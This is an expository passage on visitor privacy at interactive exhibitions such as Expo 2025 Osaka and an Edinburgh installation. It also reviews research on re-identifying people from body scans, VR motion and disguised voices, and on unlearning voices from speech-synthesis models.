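The telecoms company NTT did much more to limit what it kept. The camera notice for its pavilion lists every group of cameras and its purpose. In one zone, five cameras analysed visitors' facial expressions, and the fabric around the pavilion moved in response. In the next, three cameras took still images, which software turned into avatars that appeared to sing and dance on the wall. The software estimated each visitor's age group and gender and synthesised a singing voice to match. NTT recorded no sound, so it did not use visitors' own voices.

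NTT told visitors that it deleted the data used for estimation and analysis immediately after processing and would not share anything with third parties. Visitors to an exhibit designed this way still get the surprise of seeing themselves sing, but no data is left for a successor venue to inherit. This design also avoids most of the problems with withdrawing consent, because the data is gone within moments. It is not entirely clear from the notice whether the avatar images counted as analysis data, although NTT evidently meant people to think they did.

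The promise did not cover the recorded video, which NTT stored for security purposes without saying for how long. NTT maintained that nobody could identify individuals from the footage, which is hard to believe when software could read people's expressions in it.

The most sensitive processing was separate from the art. Sixteen cameras filmed the area outside the pavilion, and software estimated people's posture from their skeletal outlines to detect anyone who might be feeling unwell and alert the staff. A guess that a particular person is ill is a guess about health, so in the EU an operator would need an Article 9 exception for it. The cameras filmed passers-by who had not chosen to enter the pavilion. NTT advised people who did not want to appear on camera to avoid the pavilion's perimeter and the area in front of its sign. It gave no corresponding advice for the two zones inside, where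 presumably the only way to avoid the cameras was to stay out.

### Health data and sponsors at the Osaka Healthcare Pavilion

Shortly before the Expo opened, The Japan Times reported a more intrusive plan at the pavilion run by Osaka's prefectural and city governments. The pavilion would collect data on visitors' muscles, bones, skin, hair, teeth and cognition, along with their email addresses and dates of birth, and generate avatars from the data. The operator intended to remove identifying information and then give the data to sponsor companies. To take part, visitors had to consent to terms that covered the privacy policies of more than ten sponsors.

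One of those policies, published by SBI Holdings, a sponsor, contradicted the plan. Under it, the company would receive the data before anyone removed the identifying details. The pavilion's operator called this a factual error. An SBI official replied that the operator had checked the policy before SBI published it. At the time of the report, the two sides were still considering whether to correct the policy.

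Hiroshi Miyashita, a specialist in information law at Chuo University, told the newspaper that consent must cover the same data at every stage. If the documents describe different data, he said, the consent should be considered invalid and passing the data on could be illegal. The mistake also suggests that no one expected visitors to read the policies closely. A visitor who read them all would have found two incompatible accounts of what would happen to her health data, and no way to know which was true.

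Correcting SBI's text would not have answered the other objection, that companies might recognise people in the data even without names. The two governments said they would alter the data to prevent identification. *Too Much Information*, by the technology journalist Akiko Takahashi, reports that critics replied that a company could compare the altered data with the originals or with other data it already held (Takahashi). The critics have a good point, because a record combining bone, skin, teeth and cognitive measurements may match only one person. The strength of their objection depends on whether a sponsor already holds health records for comparison.

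The pavilion later changed its policy to state that it would not use participants' information for unnecessary purposes, except as the Act on the Protection of Personal Information and other laws permit. Takahashi credits media scrutiny for the change. The new policy protects visitors little, since any company that wants data can explain why it is necessary, and the exception leaves visitors with roughly the protection the law already gave them.

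### The dispute over the Expo ID

Visitors had to agree to a broader collection of data before they reached any pavilion. To buy an electronic ticket they needed an Expo ID, which required them to agree to a "personal information protection policy". Besides the names, addresses and card numbers that any ticket shop might collect, the policy listed location, face photographs, fingerprints, employer and department, social media accounts and passwords, disability, marital status, and whether the person had children.

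The organisers said they needed such a wide list to manage many kinds of event. People online called the list frightening and asked what the information was for. After members of Japan's parliament pressed the minister responsible for the Expo, Yoshitaka Itō, the organisers removed some items, including fingerprints and social media details, and limited which recipients, such as pavilion exhibitors, could have the information.

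Takahashi argues that the original approach "could be judged as almost criminal" by European and American enforcement standards, and that the retreat showed the organisers realised they were breaching the GDPR. The second claim goes too far, because embarrassment would explain the retreat equally well. Her argument that an event for international visitors should have had a policy acceptable worldwide is more convincing. She also doubts that a European regulator would ever fine a website operator on the other side of the world.

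The policy's main fault was that it combined the terms needed for every possible event into one agreement and attached it to the ticket. Visitors who only wanted to walk around the site had to accept terms written for face recognition and much else. Under the GDPR, such bundled consent is presumed invalid. Asking for face data only when a visitor signed up for face recognition would have avoided most of the dispute.

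### The Value and Privacy Impact Assessment

The association that ran the Expo had been working on a better way to ask visitors for consent. It convened a panel of experts on data use, which first met in March 2022. Kishimoto was a member, so his account is an insider's, and Expo staff checked its facts. The panel's main product was the Value and Privacy Impact Assessment (VPIA), a written study of a service's benefits and risks that visitors could open from the consent screen.

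Kishimoto sees two weaknesses in ordinary privacy impact assessments. They become as long and difficult as the privacy policies they are supposed to improve on, and they take the benefits for granted, although people accept a risk more readily when they get something worthwhile for it. The panel first used the GDPR's name for such studies, then considered "Value Impact Assessment". Some members thought this would look like an attempt to hide the risks, so the final name has both words.

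A service provider began with a screening checklist adapted from one used by Transport for London. A tick against any item led to a full assessment in four steps:

1. Explain what the service offers individuals and society.
2. Draw a diagram of the data flows and list the data, how the provider stores them, when it destroys them and what processing it does, including profiling.
3. Rate the risks, choose countermeasures and rate the risk that remains.
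4. Confirm that the service complies with the law, that the provider has consulted those it needed to, and that the person responsible for data has checked the result.

Lower-risk services completed only steps 1 and 4. The association checked that each full report contained the required information, then sent it to five reviewers, who stood in for ordinary users.

Using such reviewers fits the views of 13 Osaka University students, who told the panel at a workshop in July 2022 that they would trust a service more if someone similar to them had taken part in the review. They also wanted to see who had judged it safe, and to be able to trace and delete their data. The five reviewers represented the viewpoints of consumers, ethics and law, young people, international visitors and data sharing. They were not quite a cross-section of the public, since three had university affiliations and another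 came from consumer organisations.

Each reviewer answered six questions, two each on the benefits, the handling of data, and the risks and countermeasures. They could answer that they understood fully, understood for the most part, or failed to understand some part. They did not have to agree on a verdict, and the association published each person's answers separately. A provider could rewrite an unclear report and resubmit it, sometimes more than once.

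The reviewers judged whether a report was *understandable*, not whether the service was acceptable. The panel had considered grading how well a provider dealt with the issues, but decided against it because it did not want five members of the public to seem to certify a service as safe. The choice is honest, but it undermines one of the scheme's aims. Kishimoto hoped that visitors with no time to read a report could be guided by people like themselves. These visitors would learn only that people like them had understood the report, which could get full marks even if it described a plan to sell their voices.

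Ten services went through the process, eight in full and two in part.

| Service | Personal data it used | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Regional travel guides | Expo ID registration details | Full |
| EXPO2025 Personal Agent, an AI route planner | Expo ID registration details, ticket information | Full |
| Virtual Expo, an online 3D copy of the site | Expo ID registration details | Full |
| Reward programme | Ticket information | Full |
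| Digital stamp rally | Record of visits to the Virtual Expo | Full |
| App for the Better Co-Being pavilion | Expo ID log-in | Full |
| Face recognition at the entrance gates | Face data | Full |
| Face recognition for payments | Face data, ticket information | Full |
| Expo ID management system | Expo ID registration details | Partial |
| Digital ticket site | Expo ID registration details, ticket information | Partial |

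On the consent screen for a full-assessment service, an icon of a pair of scales linked to a summary of the report and the reviewers' answers. About 2.8 million users, counting repeat users more than once, set their consent to data sharing, and Kishimoto reports no notable incident and no complaints about the sharing itself. These results are good, but they are weak evidence that the assessments worked, because he doesn't say how many people opened a report before choosing or how many refused. The absence of complaints might mean that visitors were well informed, or that hardly anyone looked at the reports.

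More than 1,000 comments arrived through the site in the first month. Many visitors found the explanations clear or convincing, and some later said that they had used a service with more confidence or had found it helpful to read an opinion from someone near their own age. Others complained that the text was too long or asked for something simpler. The site had the same problem that the organisers had set out to fix, and Kishimoto and his colleagues suggest replacing some of the text with illustrations or video. People who comment on a privacy page are more interested in privacy than most, so the share who gave up halfway is probably higher than it appears from the comments.

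In August 2025 the organisers and reviewers looked back at what the assessments had missed. Face-recognition payments had been fiddly for staff, which reduced their benefit. The reward programme became less valuable to each member as more people joined. Some low-risk services might not have needed an assessment. The reviewers thought that benefits were hard to predict and might need reassessing every two months or so.

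Mirrored Body is not among the ten assessed services. Kishimoto explains that these were services in which third parties exchanged personal information tied to the Expo ID, but he does not mention the app or explain its absence. It is unclear whether the app met that criterion. Users signed in with Google or Apple, which suggests it was outside the Expo ID system, but its App Store listing records a link to the Expo's wallet that the developer later removed. A pavilion's app could qualify, because the one for Better Co-Being did.

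The published assessments cover a stamp rally and a reward programme, but not Mirrored Body, the exhibit that turned visitors' faces, bodies and voices into talking copies. The route planner's terms are public in NTT's *EXPO2025 Personal Agent Privacy Policy*, which names NTT Urban Solutions and NTT DATA Japan as the companies responsible for it. Mirrored Body collected far more intimate data, but visitors who wanted to compare its risks with its benefits had no report or reviewers' answers to consult.

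Step 2 of the scheme would have required the developer to state when it would destroy the scans, which would have raised the question of Yokohama before anybody registered. Step 3 would have dealt with random appearances and invented opinions. An exhibition could adopt the whole procedure today at modest cost, ideally also asking the reviewers whether they would consent themselves.

### Withdrawing by time stamp in Edinburgh

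*I & AI: Mirror*, a much smaller interactive exhibit shown at Inspace in Edinburgh, lets visitors withdraw without first collecting their names. It turns what they say into pictures and uses their movements to animate a character. According to Inspace's *I & AI* privacy statement, a microphone picks up the voice, but the system saves only a time-stamped transcript. A depth sensor follows the movement of the face without recording ordinary video. All the processing happens on a local computer, so no cloud company or voice supplier receives anything.

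A visitor who wants her data deleted can speak to the staff or email the artist, Jiarong Yu, and give the time of her session or describe what she said so that Yu can find the entry and delete it. All contributed data are deleted when the exhibition ends, whether or not visitors ask. The request process is close to what Article 11 of the GDPR provides for when an operator cannot tell whose data it holds. People can still exercise their rights if they supply the missing details themselves.

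Few visitors look at the clock while talking to an artwork, so the exhibit should show the time stamp on the screen or print it on a slip of paper. The transcripts are also less anonymous than the statement suggests, because a description of what someone said can help other people identify her. If a visitor told the mirror her name and street, removing the sound of her voice made little difference. The statement is also inconsistent about movement data. In one passage the system saves no files of it, but in another it stores voice and motion data locally.

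Yu's approach suits exhibits that react to a visitor for a few minutes, where the operator has little reason to ask for a name and email address. It would not work for Mirrored Body, whose users needed an account so that their replicas could recognise them and remember earlier chats.

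## Experiments on recognising people from body scans, voices and movement

Several of the venues assumed that a scan or recording cannot be traced to a person once the name is removed. Researchers have tested this assumption, some to help the police and others to expose a privacy risk.

In most of these experiments, an attacker has an unnamed capture and a reference sample, which is a capture from someone whose identity they know, and a program compares the two. In an identification task, the program tries to pick the right person from a list, and a random guess from 500 names has a 1 in 500 chance of being right. In a verification task, it decides whether two captures come from the same person, and a coin toss is right half the time. A success rate means little without the chance rate, because 20% is no better than guessing on a list of five names but 100 times better than guessing on a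 list of 500.

### Body shape

Lucas and Henneberg (2016), in *Comparing the face to the body, which is better for identification?*, used measurements of 3,982 people from the Army Anthropometry Survey. They compared eight face measurements with eight body measurements, adding one at a time until no two people shared the same combination. This consistently took fewer measurements of the body than of the face. They estimated the probability of finding a duplicate on all eight body measurements to be on the order of 10⁻²⁰, and called this result comparable with fingerprints.

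Large body measurements distinguish people best. Ear length varied by only 35 millimetres from shortest to longest in Lucas's sample, according to InDaily's *New way to identify anyone on earth* (2014). If a scanner is accurate to 5 millimetres, it can distinguish only seven ear lengths, and most people will have one of the middle ones. Hips and shoulders vary far more, so the same error matters less.

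A small example shows how quickly measurements narrow a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people visit an exhibition, and a scan sorts each measurement into ten equally common bands. Height alone leaves 10,000 people who match Marta, the visitor in the invented example. Shoulder width leaves 1,000 of those, arm length 100, foot length 10 and head size about one. In general:

people left ≈ N / (k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × …)

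Here N is the size of the crowd and each k is the number of bands a measurement adds. The formula assumes that the measurements are independent, but real ones are correlated. Tall people tend to have long arms and big feet, so somebody who knows Marta's height also knows roughly how long her arms are. Suppose that among people of her height, each further measurement has only three bands instead of ten. Five measurements then leave 100,000 / (10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or about 123 people, and it takes ten measurements to leave fewer than one.

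The measurements are correlated, which is a reason to distrust the figure of 10⁻²⁰. A group of 3,982 people contains only about 7.9 million pairs, too few to observe a rate that low, so the figure must come from a calculation. If that calculation treats the measurements as independent, the true probability is higher, perhaps much higher. The finding that a handful of measurements left no duplicates among nearly 4,000 people does not depend on the calculation.

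The study also has no success rate or chance rate, because it did not test whether an attacker could identify anyone. It showed that people's measurements differ, which is necessary but not sufficient for recognising somebody. Recognition also requires two captures of the same person to agree, and Marta may stand differently the second time or wear a thick jumper. InDaily notes that girths are unsuitable for long-term comparison, because people gain weight or muscle. Bone lengths stay stable for longer. Lucas was interested in security footage that does not show a clear face, according to the University of Adelaide's *"Body recognition" compares with fingerprint ID* (2014). An investigator has to estimate the measurements from such footage. A scanning booth gives an attacker a much better starting point, since anyone holding the 3D model can take hundreds of measurements from it years later.

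### Movement in virtual reality

People can recognise each other by movement alone, though not very well, and computers with better data are far more accurate. In a 1977 experiment with six people, friends who saw only eight moving points attached to the body named the right person 38% of the time, compared with about 17% by guessing.

*Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 511 people, made up of 378 visitors to a technology museum and 133 people from a university campus. Each person wore a virtual reality headset and held two controllers while watching five 20-second videos and answering questions after each one. The researchers had not designed these tasks to identify people. The equipment recorded the position and rotation of the head and both hands 90 times a second, and the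 researchers summarised each second of data as 90 numbers, such as the average height of the headset.

Researchers trained a program on eight of each person's ten sessions and tested whether it could identify the person in the other two. It was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. When they trained it on people watching videos and tested it on the same people answering questions, or the reverse, it was still right about 90% of the time. With only about 69 seconds of training data per person, it was right 75% of the time.

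The strongest clue to identity was headset height, which mostly reflects the wearer's height. When the researchers scrambled the height data, the program still identified people correctly 82% of the time, partly because people have habitual ways of resting their arms.

Miller and colleagues point out that everyone did the whole experiment in one go, usually in about ten minutes, without taking the headset off. The program may have learned how the headset sat on someone's head that day, or where they stood. Removing all information about where people stood lowered the accuracy only to 92.5%, but that does not show that the program would recognise the same visitors a month later.

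Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, tested whether a program could identify people from their head and hand movements. They used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. The players came from more than 40 countries and had uploaded the recordings themselves to a public leaderboard. The researchers trained the program on five minutes of movement per player and tested it on separate sessions. Given 100 seconds of new movement, it picked the right player out of all 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy. Given ten seconds, its accuracy was 73.20%. Random guessing would succeed about 0.002% of the time.

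Height alone cannot explain that result, since thousands of the players must be about the same height. Nair and colleagues argue that static traits like height are enough to tell a few hundred people apart, but that in a group this large the program has to rely on how people move. An exhibition that deletes visitors' heights from its movement files therefore removes the easiest clue to their identity but leaves others, such as the way they move.

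The result applies only partly to an exhibition. The participants were keen players of one game, reacting to the same kinds of blocks in training and in the test, and people walking past a camera give a program less to compare. Two sessions also counted as separate if the player had paused for more than ten minutes, so some of the test may have compared sessions from the same evening. However, the data came from people's homes and more than 20 types of device, which makes it more realistic than most laboratory data.

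A venue can make visitors harder to identify by recording less data. When Miller and colleagues kept only the rotation of the head, identification accuracy fell from 95.3% to 19.5%. That is still 97 times better than guessing, but the drop is a large improvement for an exhibit that only needs to track where a visitor is looking. They also suggest shifting the position data so that one person appears as tall as another.

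### How a face moves

Later experiments on movement concern the face. They matter for avatars because an avatar copies how its driver moves, even when it hides what the driver looks like. Researchers call trying to identify the driver from these movements avatar fingerprinting.

*Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that the original method starts from talking-head videos already known to be synthetic. A program learns to turn each video into a list of numbers, so that videos driven by the same person get similar lists and videos driven by different people get very different ones, whatever face appears on screen. To check a new video, the program compares its list with that of a video whose driver is known.

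An avatar's appearance is useless for identifying the person controlling it and can mislead the program. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026) describes two ways around this problem. Earlier systems located landmarks such as the corners of the mouth in every frame and learned from their geometry. The newer system instead subtracts the features of one frame from those of the next. Whatever stays the same, including most of the avatar's looks, largely cancels out, and the movement remains.

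The developers want to protect people whose faces others might animate without permission. If only Marta is authorised to drive her avatar, software could flag a video in which somebody else is driving it. But the check works only if people have recognisable habits of facial movement, and it would work equally well on a visitor who wanted to stay unknown. If Marta chose a cartoon face at an exhibit and it copied her expressions, someone with a video of her talking could, in principle, compare the two to identify her.

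The attacker would need that video, and would be answering a narrower question than "who is this?". A crude avatar that only opens its mouth and raises its eyebrows reveals very little about the person controlling it, while a realistic 3D head that reproduces small facial movements reveals more.

This also complicates the legal position of expression values. A single frame could belong to almost anybody, but a saved sequence of several seconds may be distinctive, and it would then be hard to argue that the file does not allow identification. If a venue stores Marta's facial habits to verify her identity, Article 9 applies, as it does to a voice check against impostors.

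### Measuring how well a disguised voice hides its owner

The VoicePrivacy initiative, which speech researchers formed in 2020, runs contests to build software that changes a speaker's voice but keeps the words. Such software could suit an exhibit that only responds to what visitors say, but not a talking replica, which has to sound like the person it copies.

Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report the results of the 2024 contest, in which 13 teams entered 36 systems. The test gives the attacker a lot of help:

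1. The attacker has several named recordings of each person of interest, and a copy of the disguise software.
2. They run the software on those recordings, so that both sides of the comparison have been through the same process.
3. They use it on speech from 921 other people too, and train a speaker recogniser on the results.
4. The recogniser turns each recording into an embedding and scores how similar two embeddings are. Any score above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

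The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. A low threshold produces false matches between different people, and a high one misses genuine matches. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two kinds of mistake are equally common:

EER = P(false match at θ) = P(missed match at θ)

According to *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025), an equal error rate (EER) of 0% means the attacker recognised everybody, and 50% means the attacker was only guessing. A higher EER is therefore better for the speaker.

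Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 pairs of recordings that match and 20,000 that don't. With an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, the recogniser finds 950 of the genuine matches. It also reports 1,000 false matches, so more than half of the matches it reports are wrong. A recogniser with a low EER can easily confirm a suspicion about one person, but finding a stranger in a large crowd is much harder.

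In 2024 the organisers tested every system on 1,496 recordings of 40 people reading audiobooks in English, and gave the attacker reference recordings of 29 of those people. The table gives results for ordinary speech and four of the entries. The last column shows how often a program correctly recognised which of four emotions actors were expressing in a separate set of recordings.

| Disguise | EER (guessing: 50%) | Words misrecognised | Emotions recognised (guessing: 25%) |
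|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Blend of several other speakers | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Speech re-encoded with a new identity | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Random mix of voice conversion and re-speaking | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Transcript read out by a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

The third entry looks like the best compromise, but it broke a contest rule in a way that may have weakened the attacker, so its score probably overstates its privacy. The last entry is the most private because the transcript keeps none of the original sound. It also loses nearly all the emotion, which would matter to a call centre but hardly at all to an exhibit that turns visitors' words into pictures.

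### Better attackers, lower scores

The 2024 scores were too optimistic. A high EER can mean that the disguise is good or that the attacker is bad, and the contest had used one standard attacker throughout. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, describe what happened when 11 teams tried to break seven of the disguises, including four of the best. The strongest attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. The best disguises still scored above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. (Their 2026 report on the main contest is inconsistent about this, putting the four best systems at 20% or more in one passage and below 20% in another.)

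Some of the new attackers used better recognisers. Others exploited the speaker's rhythm and the length of each syllable, which the disguises left unchanged because they altered only the sound of the voice. The problem goes beyond one contest. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) found that published research had exaggerated the protection by 74% in the worst case it identified, and attributes this to badly trained recognisers.

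The organisers therefore made the attacker stronger for the 2026 contest, which had a submission deadline of 30 June. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) describes a recogniser that learns first from about 9,000 hours of speech that software has converted from one voice to another, then from the output of the disguise under attack. But the attacker no longer knows whether the disguise has changed the speaker's gender.

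The plan includes results for some of the older disguises. One that scored 34% in 2024 now scores 21.28% with the same software, against 3.91% for ordinary speech. A simple disguise that shifts the resonances of the voice scores 4.71%, so it does almost nothing. Scores from the two years are not directly comparable because the newer attacker is stronger, according to *LiveAnon* (2026), which describes a system for disguising speech as a person talks. However, the stronger attacker is the relevant test for a venue that has already published "anonymous" recordings.

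The 2026 contest also covers French, Spanish and German, which is useful for European venues. A system that transcribes speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript scores 46.53% in French and 47.26% in German, but only 22.69% in English. This may be because the attacker learned from voice-converted English audiobooks and is worse at other languages. If so, the French and German scores will fall once somebody trains a better attacker, and a museum in Paris shouldn't rely on them. The system also makes speech much harder to understand, raising the share of misrecognised words in French from 5.67% to 22.47%.

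Some researchers want guarantees that don't depend on the skill of the latest attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) describes a voice disguise with a provable limit on what it reveals. At its most private setting, it reached an equal error rate (EER) of 41.2% on the 2024 test. Only six of the 36 contest entries had passed 40%, and none of those had a guarantee. Earlier work with a similar guarantee had stayed below 20%. The 41.2% was measured against the older attacker, so a stronger attacker could lower it, but the proven limit would still hold.

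### What an average hides

The contests' main measure is an average, but a venue's promise applies to each visitor. On undisguised speech in the 2024 test, the recogniser had an equal error rate (EER) of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men. One disguise raised the EER to 34% for women and 20% for men, while another protected men better. Marta could be much easier to recognise than the average suggests, and she would have no way of knowing.

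The EER also describes an attacker who compares two recordings, whereas a company matching an exhibition's files to its own customers would search a whole list. *Goodbye Equal Error Rate, Hello Local Information Disclosure* (Šterns, Drossos and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's heavy reliance on the EER because of this mismatch.

The US standards institute NIST tested five voice disguises developed for an American intelligence research programme, and reported in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025) that all five leaked identity. Against the best disguise, the attacker did only marginally better than random guessing, though the difference was statistically significant. Against the weakest, the right speaker was among the top 50 on the attacker's list of candidates 45% of the time. How bad that is depends on the length of the list. With 1,000 speakers,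 guessing would put the right one in the top 50 only 5% of the time.

A newer measure counts what the attacker learns in bits, where each bit halves the number of people who might be the speaker. An attacker with a list of 1,000 names needs about ten bits to identify the speaker. If the recording reveals three bits, about 125 names remain. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applies this measure to disguised voices. The measure is easier to relate to the legal tests than the EER because it shows how close an attacker has come to singling one person out.

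Disguising only the sound of a voice leaves the words, which can also identify the speaker. In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and Aloradi (2025) gave a language model only the text of the recordings from the attacker contest. It reached an average EER of 35%, and as low as 2% for some speakers. Part of this probably comes from the dataset, because the speakers were reading audiobooks and passages from the same book resemble each other. But visitors also return to the same subjects, so transcripts like those from the Edinburgh exhibit may identify their speakers even without names.

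### From the laboratory to the exhibition

In all the recognition experiments, the attacker has a reference sample. Without one, someone who steals a folder of unnamed scans cannot name anyone from body measurements or movement alone, which prevents most thieves from identifying most visitors.

An attacker needs a reference sample to put a name to a recording, but this protects a voice or a face less than a gait. Many people have posted videos of themselves talking, but few have posted their hand movements in a headset. Some organisations already hold reference samples, such as a sponsor with health records or a technology firm with years of voice commands. The venue may have both the unnamed scan and the booking. An attacker also doesn't need a name straight away. Miller and colleagues point out that a "motion signature" lets somebody link separate sessions, so naming the person in one session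 identifies them in all the others.

The voice tests use clean recordings of adults reading aloud, while an exhibition has echoes, background chatter and children, all of which make recognition harder. In the identification studies, the right person is always on the list, but a real attacker can't be sure that Marta went to the exhibition. There may also be more candidates than in the studies, since about 170,000 people used the null² app, three times the number of players in the Beat Saber study.

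But a real attacker often knows things that the experiments leave out. Suppose 100,000 people visit the museum over six months, and a former partner of Marta's knows which day she went. That leaves about 560 visitors. He has an old voice message from her, and a recogniser with an EER of 5% reduces the 560 to about 28, with a 95% chance that she is among them. He also knows her height. If one visitor in ten is about as tall as she is, only about three recordings are left, and he can listen to them. None of these clues would have been enough alone. The numbers are rough, because height and voice both vary with sex and so overlap, but the museum could not have learned of this risk from laboratory results on a single type of data.

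### "Individuals cannot be identified"

NTT made this promise about its security video, but venues should not make it about body scans, undisguised voice recordings or movement files. The claim is plainly false for ordinary speech, because a recogniser with a reference sample makes only about one mistake in 25. It is very probably false for a detailed scan, and false in at least some settings for several minutes of headset data.

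Anonymity is harder to judge for a disguised recording. If the operator of an exhibit keeps only a synthetic reading of a transcript, with names and personal details removed, a promise of anonymity may well be true. The operator would still need to say what it tested. An equal error rate (EER) is hard to interpret without the name and date of the system used to try to identify the speaker.

A promise of anonymity made in good faith can become untrue. Between 2024 and 2026, one method of disguising recordings lost more than a third of its measured protection, although the recordings had not changed. The GDPR's test for anonymity takes account of the technology available, so a file that counted as anonymous when a museum released it might not count as anonymous now, and the museum can't recall the copies. It is safer to delete files as soon as the exhibit no longer needs them and to tell visitors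 honestly about any that remain: "We have removed your name, but somebody who has another recording of you might still recognise you."

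## Experiments on removing a person from a voice or avatar model

Deleting a visitor's files doesn't always stop a model from reproducing their voice or likeness. A model trained on their recordings may still be in use, and even a model that never trained on those recordings may be able to copy the visitor.

### What deletion takes at each layer

Erasing photographs, scans and recordings is technically easy. The operator's main difficulty is finding every copy, including backups and files at suppliers.

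Templates are just as easy to erase. For an avatar, they include any running totals the software computed from the photographs. But if a system can clone a voice from a short sample, anyone with another recording of Marta, the visitor in the invented example, can use it to compute a new voice embedding in moments.

If a model or add-on file copies only one person, the operator can delete it. Saygili and colleagues make this simple by giving each customer's voice its own small file.

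Deletion becomes hard when a developer tunes one model on many people, because no part of the file belongs to any one person alone. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider can work out whose recordings went into such a model. The outsider needs some clips of the person and permission to use the model, but no access to its parameters. They give the model a clip and its transcript, ask it to say the same words, and measure how closely the result matches the original voice. A very close match suggests that the model was trained on that person's recordings.

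The researchers tried this on three speech models and report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that somebody from the training data scores higher than somebody who was not in it. Guessing gives 0.5. The test scored above 0.80 throughout and close to 1.0 in the strongest settings. The researchers did not delete any recordings, but the traces were in the model, so a studio that erased only the sound files would probably leave the traces in place. A regulator could use the same test on a studio that denies having trained on visitors, although at 0.80 the test gives the higher score to the wrong person in one comparison out of five.

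### Two ways to change a shared model

Suppose the studio trained a general speech model on thousands of visitors, and Marta then withdraws her consent. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been used. The exact method is to retrain without her:

1. Take Marta's recordings out of the training set.
2. Start a new model from random parameters.
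3. Train it on everybody else's recordings, with the same settings as before.
4. Put the new model into service and delete every copy of the old one.

Her recordings cannot influence a model that never received them, but the studio has to pay for a full training run.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, which usually takes less computation than retraining from scratch but doesn't guarantee that Marta's influence is gone. The developer might continue training on everyone else's data and hope that her influence fades, or reverse the training on her recordings so that the model gets worse at reproducing them.

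### The "Do Not Mimic My Voice" experiment

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, were the first to try unlearning on zero-shot speech synthesis. They trained a model, using the published VoiceBox design, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. Then they picked ten of those people at random, each with about 20 minutes of speech, and tried to make the model unable to copy their voices. They held back about five minutes of speech per person for testing.

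Their best method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, works like this:

1. Keep one copy of the original model unchanged as the "teacher", and make a second copy to alter.
2. Give the teacher a text but no voice sample. It reads the text in a random voice, which differs from one attempt to the next.
3. Give the second copy the same text with a recording of somebody on the removal list, and adjust its parameters so that its output moves towards the teacher's random voice.
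4. Mix in ordinary training on other people, who supply about four samples in five, so that the model can still clone them.

The training reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

L = 0.2 × L(others) + 0.8 × L(removed)

The random target matters. If the model had learned only to raise the pitch of a removed voice, anybody could lower it again.

To measure likeness, the researchers computed one speaker embedding, a, from the voice sample and another, b, from the speech the model generated from it. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two:

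similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

As a reference for reading the scale, pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when both were of the same person and 0.09 when they were of different people. The middle half of the different-speaker pairs scored between 0.02 and 0.17.

| Method | Similarity, ten removed voices | Similarity, other voices | Words misrecognised, removed voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
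| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Further training on everybody else | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% |
| Reversed training on the ten | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushing output away from the original's | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Another person's real speech as the target | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

A model retrained without the ten people's recordings copied their voices nearly as well as the original model did. It had learned from the other speakers how voices vary, and it got the rest from a three-second sample. Retraining this way counts as perfect unlearning by the usual definition, but a zero-shot model can still clone people whose recordings were not in its training data.

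Teacher-Guided Unlearning reduced similarity to the removed voices to the level found between two different people. On a scale from 1 to 5, 25 listeners rated the likeness of those voices at 4.44 before the change and 1.28 after. The method that pushed the output away from the original model's seems to score almost as well, but nearly half its words were unrecognisable, so it had probably learned to produce noise.

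Similarity scores for other people's voices fell only slightly after the removal, from 0.649 to 0.631. The drop was also small, from 0.637 to 0.622, for speakers who closely resembled a removed voice, which suggests that blocking one person would not stop a similar-sounding sister from using her own voice. The altered model was slightly worse at repairing noisy recordings and produced a less natural range of voices when it had no sample to copy.

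Removing one, three or ten people gave about the same results at this small scale. Similarity scores were 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 for the removed voices, and stayed between 0.624 and 0.631 for the others. But all ten requests arrived at once, whereas requests at a museum would arrive at different times.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker could undo the removal by retraining the model on the removed people. With 15 minutes of speech from each person, retraining recovered the voices with a score of 0.735, but the model lost much of its ability to copy anyone else. With one minute each, the attack failed. An attacker with 15 minutes of clean speech could fine-tune a different model instead, so the removal mainly stops people who have only a short clip.

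These measurements all concern the speech that the model produces. They do not show that the ten people's data have gone from its parameters, and Teacher-Guided Unlearning trains on more of their speech in order to suppress it. This method stops the model from copying their voices, whereas retraining removes their data but leaves the model able to copy them. Somebody who uses the right to erasure is entitled to have their data removed, and probably expects the copying to stop as well.

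### When the requests keep coming

Some of the same researchers also tested removal requests that arrive one at a time. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to one person, then a second, then a third. The similarity between the generated voice and the first person's real voice fell from 0.721 to 0.164, then rose to 0.612 when the model unlearned the second person. The training that preserves the model's general cloning ability also restored its ability to clone the first person.

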